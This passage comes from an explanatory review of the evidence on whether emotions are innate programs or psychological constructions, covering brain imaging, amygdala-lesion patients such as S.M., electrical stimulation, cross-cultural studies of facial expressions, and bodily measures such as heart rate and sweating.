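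It is also unclear what the clusters represent. Westlin and colleagues compared them with 73 features of the clips' content, such as objects, scenes and actions, and found shared information of only about 0.03. The clusters shared more information, 0.19, with the scanning session in which the person had watched the clip. The researchers regard this as low too, and they do not claim to know what produced the clusters.

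But on these figures the clusters were more closely related to when someone watched a clip than to what was in it. Changes in the scanner, or in how tired the person was, may have influenced the clusters more than the clips did. Brains respond differently to a face and a landscape, and if the analysis barely detected that difference, it could easily have missed one between fear and disgust.

The reanalysis therefore gives good reason to doubt that brain activity falls naturally into 27 emotional clusters. It does not challenge the results of the other two comparisons, which Westlin and colleagues did not repeat. But they criticize all three comparisons because the five people in the scanner never reported what they felt. The ratings came from other people, so nobody knows whether a clip that disgusted most viewers also disgusted the person in the scanner. A computer might also predict a rating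 of disgust partly from the brain's response to the sight of a wound or rotten food. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the prediction still works for disgusting clips with very different contents.

### Two memories of the same emotion

Asking people to relive events from their own lives avoids some of these problems, because each person can choose something that actually made them angry. In *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory*, Gündem, Potočnik and colleagues (2022) asked 37 people to each choose two angry, two sad, two happy and two neutral events. In the scanner, a word reminded them of each event, and they relived it with their eyes closed for about a minute. The team, which included Barrett, tested six predictions of basic emotion theory and two of constructionism.

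Most of the results favoured constructionism. No region was more active in one emotion than in both of the others. When Gündem and colleagues compared emotional memories with neutral ones, they found no area that both angry memories activated, and none that both sad memories activated. The two happy memories activated some of the same areas, but these were mostly visual areas outside the regions that researchers usually associate with emotion. No emotion activated any one area in more than a fifth of the participants. Brain activity was also more similar between one person's anger and sadness than between two people's anger.

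Some findings fitted basic emotion theory better. Different people's brain patterns for happiness resembled one another more than they resembled patterns for anger or sadness, and the same was true on average across all three emotions. In one analysis, the patterns for two of a person's angry memories were also more alike than the patterns for an angry memory and a sad or happy one.

The evidence for constructionism is weaker than it appears from the count of predictions. With only two events per emotion, a common brain area could have been missed. One person's brain patterns for anger and sadness could resemble each other because of the shape of that person's brain or how they picture memories, and both explanations are compatible with either theory.

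Gündem and colleagues also changed the comparison when they tested whether the three emotions activated the same areas, as constructionists predict. They compared the emotional memories with a general baseline instead of with neutral memories, because constructionists expect neutral and emotional events to use the same systems, and subtracting one from the other would remove the activity they were looking for. But remembering anything for a minute with closed eyes will activate many of the same areas, and the researchers acknowledge that this may account for part of the overlap.

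Even a brain pattern that identified fear in everyone would not show what produces the fear. Celeghin and colleagues point out that imaging can show which brain regions are involved in an emotion but not which ones it needs. A region might be active in frightened people because they are remembering an earlier danger or getting ready to move, and they might be just as frightened without that activity.

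## What brain damage, stimulation and animal circuits show

Researchers test whether fear depends on a brain region by comparing people who have lost that region with people who still have it. If people without the region can still be afraid, fear does not require it. Electrical stimulation tests whether activity in a region is enough to produce an emotion. Both methods are imprecise, because disease also damages tissue outside the region, the brain may reorganize itself over the years, and electric current affects connected areas. Researchers can target regions far more precisely in animals, but animals cannot report what they feel.

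### The woman who was not afraid

The best-known evidence concerns S.M., a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that calcified almost all of her amygdala on both sides of the brain. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal, but she has great difficulty recognizing fear in other people's faces. *Fear and the Human Amygdala* (Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues, 1995) notes that people with this kind of damage can still recognize whose face they are looking at. The Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes* suggests that the amygdala helps people attend to the whites of someone's widened eyes, an explanation that has little to do with a fear program. If so, S.M. may misread frightened faces because she misses the most useful part of them.

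She also seemed to feel no fear herself. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, took her to an exotic pet shop because she had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders. She held a snake for more than three minutes, asked 15 times to touch a larger, more dangerous one, and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers around dark corners and frightened one of the actors by poking him in the head. Frightening films entertained her, but films meant to evoke disgust or happiness did evoke those emotions.

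For three months she also rated 50 emotion words whenever a handheld computer prompted her, at random moments. She consistently gave six of them the lowest possible score: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. People had held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she remembered being upset and angry, but not afraid.

This is close to what basic emotion theory predicts. S.M. lost both the feeling of fear and the urge to escape, but she could still feel anger, disgust and happiness. Feinstein and colleagues could not record her heart rate or sweating on these outings, and they had no diaries from healthy people for comparison. But her behaviour with the snakes would be hard to explain as a quirk of how she fills in questionnaires.

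Her case is also a problem for any simple account in which fear is arousal plus the concept of fear. S.M. was excited in the haunted house and knew that most people would find the films scary, so she had both, yet she felt as she does on a rollercoaster. Constructionists can reply that knowing what frightens other people is not enough, since Barrett's concepts also prepare the body for action. They can also point out that S.M. is very poor at fear conditioning, in which people learn to fear a harmless signal because something unpleasant follows it. A brain that builds fear from past dangers would struggle to do so if it could not learn from them. Her loss of guilt and shame, if it is real, also suggests that the damage affected more than one emotion.

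### Panic without an amygdala

Two years later, Feinstein's team managed to frighten her. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes how S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage took one deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks.

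All three patients panicked, but only three of the 12 healthy people did. If amygdala damage made no difference, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance that the six people who panicked would include all three patients, so a healthy amygdala may even restrain panic. Before the test, however, the patients were calm, while many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up. The patients could panic once they had breathed the gas, but apparently could not fear it in advance.

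So the amygdala cannot be the source of all fear. Basic emotion theorists who had treated it that way have to drop that claim, but they can keep the idea of a fear program. Feinstein and colleagues had already suggested in 2011 that S.M. could still see a snake normally and that her brainstem and hypothalamus could still organize a fear response, but that the damage had cut the link between what she saw and that response. They predicted that a threat from inside the body might not need that link, and the carbon dioxide result supported their prediction.

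Barrett concludes instead that people do not need an amygdala to experience or perceive fear, which fits her view that several circuits can produce the same emotion. But the patients said the sensations were completely new to them, and S.M. had not felt terror since adolescence. If brains assemble fear from similar past events, it is surprising that S.M.'s did so within seconds. A constructionist can explain the result, since she had presumably been short of breath before and knew what panic was. But unlike Feinstein's explanation, this one came after the experiment.

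Panic at suffocating may also differ from fear of a snake. That would fit a theory of several narrower programs better than a theory of one fear program or one general system.

### Similar damage, different outcomes

The other two women in the carbon dioxide experiment, A.M. and B.G., are identical twins. Becker, Mihov and colleagues found in *Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala* that the twins have the same mutation and almost equally large areas of damage. B.G. misread 92 per cent of fearful faces, compared with 16 per cent for healthy women, while A.M. did not differ reliably from the healthy women. A.M. also startled more at a sudden noise when looking at an unpleasant picture, as most people do, and had 17 people in her social network, while her sister had nine. When A.M. saw fearful faces in a scanner, parts of her cortex that may help people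 imitate and empathize with others were unusually active. Becker and colleagues think these areas had taken over some of the amygdala's functions.

People can therefore learn, or relearn, to recognize fear without an amygdala. Constructionists see this as an example of different brain circuits doing the same job. But recovery is compatible with basic emotion theory, and is to be expected when a brain has had years to adapt to a slow disease. People can also recognize fear in a photograph without feeling afraid.

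The twin who was better at reading fear seemed less prone to panic. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug that affects the body much as adrenaline does. Both became anxious, but only B.G. panicked. That difference alone is weak evidence, since 11 of 15 healthy women did not panic either. But all the healthy women felt short of breath, and A.M. did not. Both twins also needed a larger dose than most healthy people before they noticed any change in their heartbeat or breathing. The amygdala may therefore help the brain sense the state of the body, which would make it useful for many emotions besides fear.

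Damage to one part of the amygdala can make people more fearful. Knowable Magazine's *A social compass in the brain* describes research on people in South Africa with a mutation that damages mainly the basolateral amygdala. Neuroscientist Jack van Honk's team expected these patients to be as fearless as S.M., but the patients reacted more strongly to threats than other people and were often anxious. In rats, the basolateral amygdala helps an animal weigh the consequences of its actions, while the central-medial part, which seems to be intact in the South African patients, is more closely involved in freezing and fleeing. Because these parts do different things, neither theory can make clear predictions about the amygdala as a whole.

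The same patients made unusual decisions about other people, such as trusting strangers with large sums of money. In one experiment, their generosity fell steeply as the recipients became less close to them, but when they only had to squeeze a handle to earn money for someone, they squeezed as hard for strangers as for loved ones. Van Honk's team thinks they have trouble weighing their own interests against other people's. This idea is still speculative, but it is very different from the view that the damaged area is a fear centre.

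### Electrodes, the insula and disgust

Before operating on people with severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and pass small currents through them to learn what the surrounding tissue does. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, reviewed the records of 500 such patients in Beijing, with about 10,000 electrode contacts in total. They excluded contacts where the current had set off seizure-like activity or the feelings that came before a patient's usual seizures. That left 85 contacts, in 29 patients, where stimulation produced an emotion. Sixteen patients felt fear, nine happiness, three anxiety and three depression; two patients felt two of these emotions and are counted twice.

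No region reliably produced just one emotion. Stimulating the hippocampus, which is important for memory, frightened six patients, made one happy and made another depressed. Stimulating the amygdala frightened one patient and made one anxious. Within a single patient, however, stimulating the hippocampus had consistent effects. One patient felt happy during five different stimulations, and another felt depressed during all four.

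These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each emotion has its own spot in the brain. They do not rule out distinct circuits, since the current may have reached different circuits in different people. The researchers also could not compare regions fairly, because doctors placed the electrodes wherever they suspected epilepsy. The hippocampus may have produced more fear than the amygdala only because it contained more electrodes.

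Constructionists also need to explain how a three-second current could make some patients happy and others afraid, when all of them were in hospital for the same reason and had nothing threatening or rewarding in front of them. Stimulating the hippocampus might have brought back different memories, which would fit the theory well, but to check this, researchers would need to ask patients what came to mind.

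S.M. lost fear but kept disgust, which might only mean that fear is easier to lose. A patient who lost disgust but kept fear would show that the two can fail independently. Imaging had linked disgust to the insula, so people with insula damage were the obvious candidates. In Liu's study, stimulating the insula frightened two people, made two happy, depressed two and made one anxious, but disgusted nobody. None of the other regions produced disgust when stimulated either, so this is weak evidence that the insula has no special role in disgust.

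One form of dementia makes speech slow and effortful. According to *Empathy in primary progressive aphasia*, it mainly shrinks an area on the left side of the brain that includes part of the insula. In *Discrete Neural Correlates for the Recognition of Negative Emotions*, patients with this dementia recognized 73 per cent of disgusted faces, not reliably fewer than the 86 per cent that healthy people recognized. They recognized only 56 per cent of angry faces, compared with 83 per cent for healthy people. If the insula ran a disgust program that people also used to recognize disgust, one would expect the disease to impair recognition of disgust more than recognition of anger. The disease affects more than the insula, though, and a healthy right insula might be enough to recognize disgust. Patients who have trouble naming a disgusted face may also still feel disgust at rotten food. On this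 evidence, the link between the insula and disgust is much weaker than the link between the amygdala and fear of outside threats.

### Losing the concepts

If people need concepts to tell one emotion from another, those who lose the concepts should stop seeing the difference between anger and fear. Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues tested this in *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss* (2014) with three people with semantic dementia, who were losing the meanings of words. The researchers asked them to sort photographs of posed angry, disgusted, fearful, sad, happy and neutral expressions into whatever groups seemed meaningful.

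All but two of the 44 healthy older people made at least six piles, while the patients made three or four. One patient called his piles "happy", "nothing" and "rough", and another described two of hers as "not up" and "really not up at all". The patients rarely confused pleasant faces with unpleasant ones. When the researchers started six piles for them, each with an example of one expression, one patient sorted every picture correctly and the other two improved, so they could see the differences between the faces. Giving two of the patients the emotion words did not help.

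The result fits constructionism well, but three patients are weak evidence. One of them did not differ significantly from the healthy group in how often she confused one negative face with another. The error scores also depend on the number of piles. Anyone who puts all four negative expressions in one pile will misplace half of the photographs, so the patients' high error rates mostly reflect how few piles they made. And because Lindquist's team did not test people with other brain diseases, the study cannot show that the patients sorted the faces this way because they had lost concepts.

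Larger studies suggest that it was only part of the reason. In *Discrete Neural Correlates*, people with semantic dementia still named 60 per cent of angry faces and 52 per cent of disgusted ones correctly, far more than guessing among six emotions would produce. Patients with two other kinds of dementia did about as badly with anger. Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011) found similar difficulties in semantic dementia, Alzheimer's disease and a dementia that mainly changes behaviour, in *One Size Does Not Fit All*. *A tale of two hemispheres* compared people whose semantic dementia had mostly damaged the left or the right side of the brain. Those with damage on the right had trouble recognizing anger even after the researchers allowed for how much knowledge of meanings the patients had lost.

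The best evidence that concepts play a role comes from people who still have them but struggle to retrieve them. In *Impaired emotion perception and categorization in semantic aphasia*, Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies (2021) gave the sorting task to seven people who had this problem after a stroke. They too could separate pleasant faces from unpleasant ones but mixed up the negative emotions. Unlike the patients with dementia, they did better when they could see the emotion words, and the words helped them more than they helped healthy people. This fits the idea that a word can help someone retrieve a concept but cannot replace one they have lost.

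Basic emotion theorists therefore have to accept that learned concepts play some part in reading faces. But all these patients were judging photographs of strangers. Someone who puts angry and frightened faces in the same pile may still shout when a driver cuts in and run when a dog attacks. Reactions in situations like these would decide whether emotions themselves depend on concepts.

### Circuits in animals

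Most of what scientists know about emotional circuits comes from animals. Adolphs notes in *The Biology of Fear* (2013) that rodent studies have found highly specific fear circuits, while human brain imaging seems to show the opposite. The typical experiment pairs a tone with a mild shock until the tone alone makes a rat freeze. Phelps and LeDoux (2005) describe how such work traced this learning to the amygdala, and to particular connections between cells and chemical changes within them. If researchers damage the amygdala, the rat no longer freezes at the tone.

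Other behaviours besides freezing have known circuits. Birch (2023), in *Emotionless animals?*, lists circuits for maternal behaviour, sex and the pursuit of rewards in rats, and for attack in cats. Panksepp thought the feelings themselves arose mainly in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and did not need the cortex. Birch regards these circuits as perhaps the strongest evidence for basic emotions, and they are better evidence than the blurred averages that brain scans produce.

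Barrett and other constructionists doubt that some of these systems, including PLAY and PANIC, have distinct circuits. They accept that other circuits exist but deny that these are emotions. LeDoux, whose laboratory did much of the work on freezing, makes the second argument. He thinks the circuit detects a threat and triggers a defence, but that a conscious feeling of fear requires the cortex to represent what is happening. Calling both "fear" makes it easy to assume that whatever produces the freezing also produces the feeling.

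The distinction affects how much we can infer from behaviour. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* notes that people who breathe high concentrations of carbon dioxide report feeling paralysed or wanting to flee, and that rats respond with similar defensive behaviour. It treats this as some evidence that rats also feel anxiety, fear or panic. LeDoux would say the similarity shows only that rats and people defend themselves in similar ways.

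Even the circuits may differ between mice and humans. Before the experiment with S.M., the Iowa psychiatrist John Wemmie had found that the amygdala in mice detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear. He expected the women without a working amygdala to stay calm, and was astonished when they panicked after inhaling the gas.

S.M.'s case is consistent with both Panksepp's view and LeDoux's. Her defensive behaviour and her feeling of fear disappeared together in the pet shop and returned together with the gas, as Panksepp would expect if one system produced both. But LeDoux could reply that in the pet shop her cortex had no defensive response to represent. To test between the two views, researchers need cases of defensive behaviour without felt fear. People's facial muscles sometimes twitch in response to faces they have not consciously seen, but this is a much smaller reaction than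 fleeing.

### Whether animals have emotions

LeDoux's reply leaves open what a frightened animal feels. Birch argues that Barrett's theory goes further and makes it unlikely that any nonhuman animal has emotions. In her theory, an emotion requires a concept, and Birch compares the concept of fear to that of money, which covers a coin, a banknote and a number on a screen. He thinks the concept of fear also depends on social expectations about how to respond to a threat. Barrett has written that, as far as anyone knows, only humans have brains that can form abstractions on this scale.

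Barrett responds that an animal's fear is real for the people watching it, though not necessarily for the animal. Birch finds this unconvincing. If the mouse does not feel afraid, people who call it afraid are describing something that only resembles fear. If it does, its feeling cannot depend on what people think of it, just as one person's fear does not depend on somebody else noticing it.

He suggests changing the theory instead. Learned concepts affect how wine tastes to an expert, but "citrus" still refers to something real in the wine's chemistry. Emotion concepts might similarly refer to real similarities between states of the brain and body, which different people and species group differently. A dog could then have emotions without human concepts, though perhaps not quite the same emotions as humans.

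This version fits the evidence on animal circuits much better than Barrett's own, but it would be difficult to test. Birch allows that one concept might cover several different circuits and that imaging may never pick them out easily, so failing to find what cases of fear have in common would not count against his view. It would be easier to test if he could say in advance which circuits a dog's version of fear should include.

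Birch also argues that animals' welfare would matter even if they had no emotions. In Barrett's theory, animals can feel good or bad without any emotion concept, and Birch argues that this is enough for them to matter morally in utilitarian ethics, Christine Korsgaard's Kantian ethics and Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice. But a keeper who knows only that an animal feels bad cannot tell whether to remove a threat, treat an injury or give it something to do.

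## Whether faces and bodies signal the same emotions everywhere

Whether people everywhere make the same face when angry is a separate question from whether they all see anger in the same face. Theatre audiences, for example, know what a villain's sneer means, though few real villains sneer. For a machine that learns values, the faces people make matter more, because they determine P(S | E, c), the probability of a signal given an emotion and its context. But most cross-cultural research has tested how people read faces, perhaps because it is easier to show photographs to people in a remote village than to reliably make them angry. In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues found no studies that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional events.

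### Reading faces in remote societies

In the late 1960s Ekman and Friesen read very short stories to the Fore of New Guinea. In one, a man's friends have come and he is happy. In another, a woman's child has died and she feels very sad. After each story, an adult chose from three photographs of posed faces. For most emotions, large majorities chose the face Ekman and Friesen had predicted. The main exception was fear, which the Fore could not reliably tell from surprise when both faces were among the three.

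Expressions therefore cannot be arbitrary, but the task made the right answer much easier to guess. Suppose a woman can tell whether a face is pleasant or unpleasant, but nothing more. After the story about the dead child, she sees a smile, a scowl and a frown. She rules out the smile and guesses between the other two, so she is right half the time instead of the third expected from pure guessing. Over many trials, she would seem to recognize sadness.

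In *Perceptions of Emotion from Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Himba people in Namibia and a comparison group in the United States to sort photographs of posed faces into piles by emotion. Without emotion words to sort by, the Americans made roughly the piles that basic emotion theory predicts, and the Himba did not. Many of the Himba described the faces by what the person was doing, such as laughing or looking at something. When the researchers supplied emotion words, both groups came closer to the predicted piles, so the Himba's reading of faces looked more universal, but a large difference between the groups remained.

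Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found a sharper disagreement in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. In *The Fear Gasping Face as a Threat Display in a Melanesian Society* (2016), Trobriand adolescents consistently matched the wide-eyed, gasping face with anger and threat. Basic emotion theorists regard that face as the expression of fear. When asked which of several faces was threatening, the adolescents chose the gasping one, while people in Spain chose the scowl. Barrett and colleagues note that the Maori of New Zealand also read the gasping face as a threat. This is close to the kind of disagreement that Ekman had said would count against universality.

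Crivelli and other colleagues then tested some of Ekman's own evidence. During his visits to the Fore, Ekman had photographed people in their daily lives and used what he knew of each situation to decide which emotion the face expressed. Trobrianders who saw these photographs agreed with him no more often than chance would predict, whether they used their own words or chose from a list of nine. They did not know the situations, so they may have misread faces that Ekman had interpreted correctly, but the experiment still shows that the faces alone were not enough for them to recognize the emotions he had identified.

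The same pattern appears across the literature. When people in industrialized countries choose from a short list of emotions, Barrett and colleagues rate their agreement with the predicted labels as moderate to strong. When people find their own words, the rating drops to weak to moderate. In remote societies, studies that offered a list found moderate to strong agreement if published before 2008, and weak to moderate agreement if published later. Later studies that let people in remote societies answer freely did not support the predictions. Differences in method are a more likely explanation for this decline than growing contact with the outside world, since films and advertisements should have made people's answers more alike. Yet a 2002 review of 87 studies of how people read emotion found that 83 had used only a list.

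Of all facial expressions, smiles have the best evidence for a universal meaning. According to *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, Barrett accepts that people in many cultures link smiling faces with happiness. But she points out that happiness is usually the only pleasant emotion in these experiments, so people can identify it just by noticing that a face looks pleasant. She also suggests that smiling may have become a symbol of happiness only in the last few hundred years, based on the classicist Mary Beard's argument that the ancient Romans did not smile when they were happy. Another classicist, Roland Mayer, has disputed this, and Byrnes finds his case much stronger.

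A robot that only sorted faces into pleasant and unpleasant would therefore rely on the part of face reading that varies least between societies. If it also interpreted a Trobriander's gasping face as fear, it might try to reassure someone who was threatening it.

### How often people make the predicted face

Ekman also asked the Fore to show how their faces would look if they were the people in his stories. American students watched videotapes of nine Fore and chose from six emotions. They picked the intended emotion 73 per cent of the time for happiness, 68 per cent for sadness, 51 per cent for anger, 46 per cent for disgust, 27 per cent for surprise and 18 per cent for fear. Guessing would have produced about 17 per cent, so the students did no better than chance on fear.

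Larger studies have asked students in Canada and Gabon, and in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States, to pose emotions. Barrett and colleagues rate the match between the poses and the predicted faces as moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise. But the students were showing what they believed an angry face looks like, and people's faces match that belief much less often when something actually makes them angry.

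Juan Durán, José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and colleagues have pooled the studies that measured faces during real emotional episodes. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2018 version covering 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the predicted face in 22 per cent of emotional episodes, with averages for individual emotions ranging from 11 to 35 per cent. Other studies measured how strongly the face moved and how strong the emotion was. The average correlation between the two was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

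The most recent review, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), covers how often people feeling an emotion make the face predicted for it. In the studies that coded the full predicted expression, muscle by muscle, the average rate was 0.13, or about one time in eight. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that there was no meaningful link between emotions and their predicted faces.

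In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Zachary Witkower and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They point out that the link is up to 1.5 times as strong as the average effect in social psychology, and stronger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects collected in earlier reviews of the field. They also object that the main analyses left out studies that followed the same person through several emotions, and that the analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement. They expect the link would be even stronger with these studies included.

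Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.31 is respectable in social psychology, where most behaviour has many causes, and it is far too large for facial expressions to be arbitrary. But it accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation, so it is of limited use for working out what a particular person feels. It is also much lower than Ekman's theory requires, though it fits Keltner's looser version.

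Basic emotion theorists object more convincingly that some people in these experiments may not have felt the emotion. Researchers have no objective test for anger, so they rely on what participants report, what observers think, or their own view of what should make someone angry. If a film angered only half of its viewers, and only angry viewers scowled, a measured rate of 22 per cent would mean that 44 per cent of the angry viewers had scowled. That would make the evidence moderate rather than weak, but still well short of strong.

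Judo fighters who have just won a match are presumably happy, but in two studies most did not show a Duchenne smile, the kind that reaches the eyes and that many psychologists regard as a sign of genuine happiness. In one study 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, and in the other 25 of 119 did. All eight smiles in the smaller study came while the fighter was interacting with somebody. Engagement with the audience predicted winners' smiles better than their reported happiness did. Olympic medallists similarly smiled on the podium when facing the crowd, but not while waiting behind the podium or turning towards the flags.

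These athletes had little reason to hide their happiness, so this is close to a fair test of the theory. Judo winners are exhausted and out of breath, which may interfere with smiling, but that would not explain why the medallists stopped smiling when they turned away from the crowd. Fridlund's explanation, that people smile mainly to communicate with others, fits both findings better. If he is right, a robot watching a woman alone at her desk will see fewer smiles than her happiness would suggest, and her smile at a guest may have more to do with the guest than with how she feels.

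### Babies, children and people born blind

Babies, unlike adults, cannot hide what they feel to follow display rules. If people inherit the predicted expressions, babies' faces should therefore show them clearly, at least once the relevant muscles and nerves have matured.

Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to produce several emotions in one-year-olds. When they held a baby's arm still, which was meant to cause anger, 24 per cent of the babies made the facial movements predicted for anger, 25 per cent those for joy and 54 per cent those for surprise, with some babies making more than one. When a masked stranger approached, 13 per cent made the movements predicted for fear and 37 per cent those for joy. In another study, 11-month-olds in the United States, China and Japan met a growling toy gorilla or had their arms held. Observers who watched the babies'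 bodies judged them to be frightened or angry, but the babies' faces moved the same way in both situations.

Some of these movements may have nothing to do with emotion. Young babies raise their eyebrows when they open their mouths, which makes them look surprised even when they aren't. Newborns wrinkle their noses at sour liquids, as basic emotion theory predicts for disgust, but in some studies they also do so at sweet ones. It is also hard to know what babies feel. A masked stranger might amuse some of them, in which case their joyful faces would show what they felt. Babies' faces and voices do convey distress, interest and arousal fairly well, which is often all a parent needs to know.

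Older children are easier to interpret because they argue. Researchers filmed families at home for four days and picked out the moments likely to make a child angry, such as squabbles with a sibling or a parent's refusal. The children scowled in 16 per cent of these moments, whined in about 21 per cent and raised their voices in 42 per cent. The researchers suggest that whining works better than scowling on parents, who can ignore a face more easily than a noise. A household robot would therefore probably learn more about a child's annoyance with a microphone than with a camera.

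People born blind provide the test Ekman was waiting for in 1992. A 2018 review found 13 studies since 1980 that filmed blind people and systematically coded their faces. During emotional events, blind people moved their faces much as sighted people did, but neither group made the predicted faces at all reliably. When researchers asked people to pose emotions, sighted people came closer to the predicted faces than blind people did.

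Blind and sighted people make similar spontaneous faces, which is good evidence that people don't learn to move their faces mainly by watching others. This supports inheritance, although blind people can also learn about expressions from conversation. Their posed faces differ, which suggests that people learn the standard picture of an angry face largely by sight. So people may inherit many of the movements but learn from their culture which of them to call an angry face.

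If children learn that picture from the faces around them, they should see examples of it. Katie Hoemann, Jeffrey Girard and colleagues tested this with hour-long recordings made each month in the homes of babies aged 6 to 17 months. According to the University of Kansas' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*, published in November 2026, the babies seldom saw a full face. When they did, the face matched the predicted happy expression 12 per cent of the time, and the other predicted expressions were rarer.

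This 12 per cent is a different kind of number from the rates above, because nobody measured what the adults were feeling. Suppose the adults made the happy face only when they were happy. If they were happy for 15 per cent of the time their faces were visible, they made it for 80 per cent of that happy time. If they were happy for 60 per cent, they made it for only 20 per cent of it. The recordings therefore cannot show how reliable a smile is. They do show that babies hardly ever see the big toothy grins and exaggerated scowls that researchers test them with. This makes it less likely that babies learn emotions by matching words to standard faces. Hoemann thinks they draw on a much wider range of clues, including words, gestures and touch.

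### Actors and six million videos

If people rarely make the predicted faces because experiments are too dull to move them, professional actors might make those faces more often. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied 604 photographs of actors in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*. The photographs came from two books by Howard Schatz, who gave well-known actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a man in a Porsche backs into a biker's Harley just as the biker comes out of a bar. Volunteers read the scenes without seeing the photographs and rated how strongly each scene evoked each of 13 emotions. Three trained coders recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved.

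Le Mau and colleagues scored how closely an actor's face matched the predicted one by doubling the number of movements the two faces shared and dividing by the total number of movements in both. If an actor makes three movements, the predicted face has five, and they share two, the score is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. Only fear, happiness and surprise reached even moderate levels of both reliability and specificity. Anger did not, although it had the most scenes (128).

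The team also had a computer group the scenes by their emotional ratings and choose the grouping in which the actors' faces were most alike. Of the 80 groups it produced, only one resembled a single predicted expression, that of fear. In 34 groups the faces were at least moderately similar, and many of these groups were more consistent than the standard emotion categories. This appears to support the constructionist idea that facial expressions depend on narrower kinds of situation. However, 10 of the 12 most consistent groups contained only two to four faces. When a computer groups 604 photographs and chooses the grouping with the most similar faces, some small groups will contain similar faces by chance.

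Actors' poses are weak evidence about how often angry people scowl, because actors may avoid an obvious scowl that audiences would find crude, and many of the scenes call for mixed feelings. The poses are stronger evidence against using standard photographs to train people or machines, because they show that actors can portray anger believably in many other ways.

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues found more support for universality, using far more data. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), published in *Nature*, they used neural networks to analyse six million online videos from 144 countries. One network sorted facial expressions into 16 types, such as amusement, awe and pain, while others identified the context, such as a wedding, fireworks or a sports match. Each type of expression was more common in some contexts than in others, and about 70 per cent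 of this pattern was the same across the 12 world regions they compared.

Barrett's main objection is that the network learned to recognize "awe" from clips labelled by English-speaking raters in India, so it reproduced those raters' judgements. Nobody knew what the people in the videos felt. The study therefore measures how often faces that English speakers would call awed appear at firework displays, not how often awed people make such faces. The raters may also have used clues other than the face. People also choose what to film and upload, so the videos probably overrepresent smiling brides.

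These objections do not explain the similarity between regions. If facial expressions varied freely between cultures, the network should have found no consistent pattern when it applied one set of raters' labels to other regions. The similarity is real, although people who share films and websites could have learned some of it from one another. It is also compatible with the low rates found in the laboratory, because an expression can be three times as common at weddings as at football matches in every region and still be absent from most faces at both.

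Barrett and colleagues describe a separate study of more than seven million internet images, which found 17 distinct facial configurations associated with "happiness" and its synonyms and five associated with "anger". Disgust was the only emotion with a single configuration.

### Heart rate, sweat and breathing

If faces are unreliable signals of emotion, a machine might measure the body instead, for example with a smartwatch. Basic emotion theorists have long expected such measurements to distinguish emotions. In 1992 Robert Levenson concluded in *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions* that there was enough evidence for a limited set of bodily differences between emotions. Thirty years later, the introduction to *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* described the question as still one of the most contentious in the field.

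*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test so far, pooling 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 participants. The table gives the average change from a resting baseline in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the measurements normally vary. By convention, a change of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Emotion | Heart rate | Bursts of sweating | Breathing rate |
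|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48 | too few studies |
| Neutral | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.09 |

Sweating distinguishes emotional episodes from neutral ones but hardly distinguishes one emotion from another. Heart rate distinguishes emotions slightly better, since it rises in anger and barely changes in disgust. But it rises about equally in anger and fear, and about equally in happiness and sadness. The table shows only averages, and studies of the same emotion often disagreed by more than chance would explain. About two thirds of the variation in heart rate across the anger studies came from real differences between them. The method researchers used to produce the emotion, such as films or memories, explained little of this variation.

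A combination of measurements might distinguish emotions even if no single measurement can, so Siegel and colleagues trained a computer to recognize five emotions and a neutral state from the whole set. It was right 31.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing. That comparison may overstate how well it did, because anger supplied about 35 per cent of the samples with heart rate data. If the computer had a similar mix to work with, it could have done as well by answering "anger" every time. But the test was also hard, because it used each study's average results instead of individual people's measurements, and more than half of the values were missing and had to be estimated.

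Levenson has argued that emotions in the laboratory may be too weak to produce their bodily patterns. This is plausible, because few people feel as angry at a film as they do at an unfaithful partner. Researchers can test the claim by recording people's bodily responses during ordinary life. Until someone finds the patterns there, the weakness of laboratory emotions is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that the patterns exist.

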